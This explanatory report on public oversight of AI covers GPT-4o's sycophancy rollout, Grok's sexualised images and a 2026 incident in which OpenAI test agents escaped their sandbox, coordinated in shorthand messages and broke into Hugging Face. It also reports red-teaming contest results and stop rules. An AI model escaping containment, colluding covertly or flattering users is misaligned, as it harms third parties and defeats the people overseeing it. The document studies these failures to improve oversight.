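OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

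OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) reports that users soon noticed its excessive flattery. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a Tuesday post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that the rollback was complete for free users but not yet for paying ones.

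The public thus helped to cause the problem and then to expose it, probably because users rate only one answer at a time with the buttons. Someone who reads a single flattering answer may enjoy it, but people who compare dozens of screenshots can see that the model praises everyone. Organisers who want a crowd to catch this kind of fault should therefore show each rater many answers from the same model. It is less certain how much the complaints sped up the rollback, since OpenAI was also watching internal signals that weekend.

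OpenAI has since promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when the metrics look good. It also planned an optional early test phase in which interested users could comment on a new model before its release, but it did not offer them a veto.

### Grok's sexualised images

In late 2025 and early 2026, people on X could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and many used it to undress them. Citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* that users made and spread at least 23,000 sexual images of children. X had never assessed Grok in its reports on the platform's risks.

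The problem was easy to notice because the images appeared on a public network, and the basic diagnosis was easy because Grok was doing what users asked. Getting anyone with power to act took longer. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation in January 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) gives the maximum fine as £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. X responded by warning users that they would face consequences for making illegal content with Grok.

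Nine months later, Ofcom had collected a large amount of evidence but had not decided whether X had broken the law. If it finds reasonable grounds to think so, it will issue a provisional view, and X will have a chance to respond before Ofcom makes a final decision. The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December.

Investigations can have effects before they end. While gathering evidence, Ofcom found that some accounts without an age check could still see pornography on X, and the company fixed this. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, also stopped people in the UK from using its separate Grok app to view, generate or share pornography, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. CNA also reports that Reuters found in tests that Grok was still producing sexualised images of people even when the user said the person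 had not consented.

The outrage over Grok also contributed to an EU ban on AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, according to Mejor Informado's *UE prohíbe deepfakes sexuales sin consentimiento y regula apps*. The ban took effect in December 2026. At the same time, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about the availability of such tools on their services. The ban covers far more software than an investigation of one company could, but it came about 11 months after the scandal, and enforcement may also be slow. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* counts only two fines so far under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, and neither was for Grok's images.

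### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that should have had no internet connection. The models, running as agents, escaped from the environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The timeline below comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | What happened | Response |
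|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | During training, agents begin leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, then reach the internet | An internal team observes examples of both |
| 27 June | A security monitor raises an alert | On-call staff link it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The shared service fails, and staff find that somebody has taken administrator control of it | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it |
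| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face detects the intrusion and cuts off access |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces the breach | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A monitor at OpenAI raises another alert at 12:03 UTC | Staff begin stopping the tests at 17:37 |
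| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the breach | It informs Hugging Face and blocks the test entirely |
| 25 July | | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

On 27 June, two weeks before the breach, OpenAI staff received a genuine monitoring alert and traced it to the right test, but let the test continue. The tests began to stop 22 days later. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises the warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

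Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that language models helped the company notice the attack by sorting its security alerts, and that AI agents then worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than days. Commercial models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used a model it could run on its own computers. The intruders' last action was at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

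### Who noticed and who stopped it

| | GPT-4o's flattery | Grok's images | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who noticed | Some testers before launch, many users after it | X users, campaigners and journalists | Staff and monitors at OpenAI, then Hugging Face |
| When | Within three days of release | Within weeks, while the images were spreading | OpenAI saw early signs more than six weeks before the breach; Hugging Face noticed within days of the first intrusion |
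| Who stopped it | OpenAI, about five days after the rollout began | X and SpaceXAI, through successive restrictions | Hugging Face ended the intrusion; OpenAI began stopping the tests six days later |
| What outsiders could force | Nothing | Fines, but no decision on the images by early December | Nothing at the time; California sued OpenAI in November |

In each case, the company that controlled the system ended the behaviour, regardless of who noticed it. The companies also had different incentives to act quickly. A flattering chatbot was embarrassing OpenAI in front of its customers, while X could blame users for requesting Grok's images.

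### Harm that no crowd can see

A chatbot usually does harm through a person who reads its answer, so there is at least one potential witness. An agent can delete files or use somebody's password without producing anything for the public to read. Nobody on social media could have complained about the attack on Hugging Face while it was going on, because the public learned of it on 16 July, three days after it had ended.

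Agents also act too quickly for a panel to meet. On 11 July, the agents shared working credentials with one another only 26 minutes after they first extracted confidential information from Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an outside review (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 that joined the attack. If 100 panel members divided up those messages and files and spent a minute on each, every member would need nearly 12 hours. Many of the messages were also in a shorthand that ordinary readers could not follow.

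Some incidents stay hidden for months. OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to Australian government websites during training in June 2026. The company apologised publicly on 28 September and admitted it should have told the authorities sooner, according to the Czech news site SMARTmania (*OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely*). California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). According to the complaint, the company had made only 27 of these incidents public (the Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*). If that is right, the public could have known about only about a third of them.

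The incidents probably varied widely in seriousness. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesperson says the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major laboratory has identified.

Showing a panel samples of an agent's work would help only partly. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so the samples can mislead the panel about how the agent behaves elsewhere.

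### Public red-teaming

In public red-teaming, organisers invite many people to provoke a model into breaking its rules, ideally before release. The best-known early exercise took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hackers' convention in Las Vegas. About 2,200 people had 50 minutes each to attack language models from eight companies, for example by extracting a hidden credit card number or persuading a model to state a falsehood. Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that helped run the event, reported that attacks succeeded in about 15% of more than 17,000 conversations.

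In spring 2025, Gray Swan, a company that runs red-teaming contests, and the UK's AI Security Institute let the public attack 22 AI agents. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000, or about one in 30, made an agent break a rule. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 3.3% chance of success, 100 attempts would produce at least one success about 97% of the time.

A large crowd can sometimes find what a smaller group has missed. Anthropic asked 183 testers to find a single method that would defeat a new filter on all ten of its forbidden questions, and none did in an estimated 3,000 hours. In February 2025 it opened a version to the public with eight levels to beat. Four of 339 participants beat them all within a week, and one of them used a single general method. Anthropic had changed the filter between the two tests so that it blocked fewer harmless requests,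 so the different results may not be due to crowd size alone.

Red-teaming works best on failures that a person can provoke. A contest to break GPT-4o's rules could easily have missed its flattery, because users got flattery without trying. OpenAI's agents left their test environment without an attacker's encouragement. Grok's image tool would have been a much better subject, because a simple request was enough to produce harmful images. But volunteers could not safely have tested for the worst images, since making a sexual image of a child can be a crime even in a test, so the developer would have had to arrange lawful testing with specialists.

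### Stop conditions agreed in advance

A panel that is too slow to make decisions during an emergency can agree beforehand on what should happen. A useful stop condition specifies an observable event, who must act, how quickly, and who may restart the system. For example, the council's residents might agree that if two tenants report the same wrong deadline, the duty officer must stop the system from answering housing questions within an hour, and a residents' committee will decide when it can start again.

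The choice of threshold is partly a question of value, which is why it suits a panel. Suppose that pausing a system costs C, whether or not the alert is genuine, and that letting it run costs H if the alert is genuine and nothing if it is false. If p is the probability that the alert is genuine, pausing is better when

p × H > C, or p > C/H.

Engineers can estimate the chance that an alert is genuine, but they have no special authority on how much worse a break-in is than an unnecessary pause. If a panel decides that a break-in is 50 times worse, staff should pause the system whenever that chance exceeds 2%. They would accept up to 49 false alarms for each real one, so the panel should hear about the consequences of those pauses before it chooses the ratio.

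OpenAI has now written a rule of this kind. When a serious alert reaches its safety, security and research teams, they have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is false. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff on 27 June would have needed proof that nothing was wrong to continue the test, whereas at the time they apparently needed a reason to stop it. Because the alert was genuine, the rule should have led to a pause.

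The rule still depends on OpenAI, which wrote it, employs the people who apply it and can change it. It may also be too slow for some attacks. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, so an hour could pass before a pause, compared with the 26 minutes on 11 July. However, OpenAI says its new monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

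A public panel would have found it hard to foresee the details, since few people in April 2026 would have proposed a rule about agents leaving one another messages. But it could have agreed on a more general rule, such as stopping any system that reaches a network its developer has barred it from. OpenAI's planned triggers include attempts to cross such boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. The global assembly that Landemore and Tang propose could set conditions like these for several companies at once, if the companies agreed to follow them.

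### Reviewing incidents and restarting systems

Investigating an incident takes long enough for a panel to take part. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has called for independent investigations of serious misbehaviour by agents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, although narrower early reports could give the public the basic facts sooner.

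The outside review of the Hugging Face breach shows how much such work depends on access. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had planned two days, but OpenAI invited them back as they raised questions about the data. They examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of what individual agents had reasoned and done. This was far too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

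OpenAI set the dates for the review and could remove any non-public information from the published text. Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted this. They took no payment, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their choices about wording and redaction. These disclosures make the review more credible, but they also show that an investigation is weaker when it depends on the company's goodwill.

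The review focused on what the agents did and did not cover the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies. So its findings do little to explain why the test continued after 27 June, which citizens would probably want to know. In a comment on the LessWrong version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argues that companies should face compulsory investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity, as happens with air crashes in the United States, which the National Transportation Safety Board investigates.

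A lawsuit can also force a company to produce documents. In California's suit against OpenAI, the state's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI was testing dangerous models in a flawed environment "without proper oversight", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). But a lawsuit may take years and can end in a settlement that leaves the facts unclear.

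A review panel could combine technical investigators, who establish what happened, with citizens, who judge whether the company took reasonable care. Juries do something similar when they hear expert witnesses. For this to work, the panel would have to choose its own questions and be able to call the staff who made the decisions, because if it only read the company's summary, it would know no more than any other reader.

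Restarting a system is probably the decision best suited to deliberation, because waiting is much less dangerous once the system is off. OpenAI took the compromised service offline on 5 July and resumed its tests two days later. By 8 July the agents had found another way out. A slower restart would have given staff time to ask what the agents had been doing with the first flaw, though it would not have guaranteed that anyone found the second.

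Delay does have drawbacks, since it can stop safety tests that might find problems and leave customers without a service they need. A panel also cannot tell whether a repaired network is secure, but it can insist that the system stay off until independent testers have tried to break the repair and published the result. After further incidents, OpenAI paused training and testing in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume when stricter safeguards were ready. The company itself will decide when they are ready. In Australia, it has promised a group of independent local experts, who are to recommend by the end of 2026 how to improve incident reporting and protect government systems.

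### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, spot anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse an output. They must also be able to intervene, or to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

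The article keeps the two-person check that Laux discussed for remote biometric identification, such as recognising people from camera footage. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control or asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and these are among the areas where a false match can do the most harm.

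Both people must confirm the match, so either one can block it. If each wrongly accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, the pair accepts only 4%. If each also wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, the pair rejects 19%. These figures don't hold if the same misleading picture leads both people to make the same mistake. Having them check separately guards against copying but not against shared errors.

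Article 14 would have done little in the three cases above. It covers only high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who qualifies for public benefits. Chatting with GPT-4o or editing a picture with Grok is not in itself a high-risk use. The Act also generally excludes research and testing before a system's release, probably including the tests from which OpenAI's agents escaped. A chatbot that explains eviction deadlines would probably fall outside Article 14 too. Other parts of the Act impose separate duties on the developers of the most capable general models.

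Article 14 does not yet apply, even to the systems it covers. The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect in July postponed them. According to a summary in the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

The law also has no provisions on public participation. The overseers will normally be employees of the organisation that uses the system, and a company could comply without consulting anyone outside it. A stop button only helps if someone is willing to press it. OpenAI could have stopped its test on 27 June, but the staff on duty judged that it did not have to.

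### Public attention and technical access

These cases only partly support the argument for public oversight that outsiders catch what insiders miss. GPT-4o is the best example, although a few of OpenAI's own testers had sensed the problem before the launch. OpenAI gave more weight to favourable statistics than to their doubts, but found the public's complaints harder to overrule. The company behind Grok could see the same images as everyone else, so the public mainly added pressure rather than information. Hugging Face was an outsider to OpenAI, but it noticed the attack because it had good monitoring and complete access to its own systems. As an affected organisation, it was in a very different position from a crowd of volunteers.

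Others argue that only people with technical access can act quickly enough. This is almost certainly right for agents, since no crowd saw the attack and a panel could not have met in time. But those with access did not respond quickly in June or early July. OpenAI claims that its new monitoring would have given more than a day's warning, but it made that assessment knowing what to look for, and the next failure may look different.

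Users and monitors are good at noticing different failures. Users are likely to notice a bad change in tone or an offensive picture, especially if many of them see it and can compare notes. They are unlikely to spot an intrusion, or a failure so rare that each person who meets it takes it for a one-off mistake. Monitors can follow an agent minute by minute, but somebody has to tell them what counts as suspicious, and a company's staff may have become used to behaviour that would alarm outsiders.

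Outside experts with access to a company's internal systems could cover part of the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on the assessment, these evaluators may see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the researchers responsible. METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. The evaluators can find problems that the public cannot see and report them to people outside OpenAI, but the announced terms do not let them halt anything. A citizens' panel could not do this technical work, but it could decide in advance which findings OpenAI must publish within a day, and which should stop a training run until somebody outside the company agrees it may continue.
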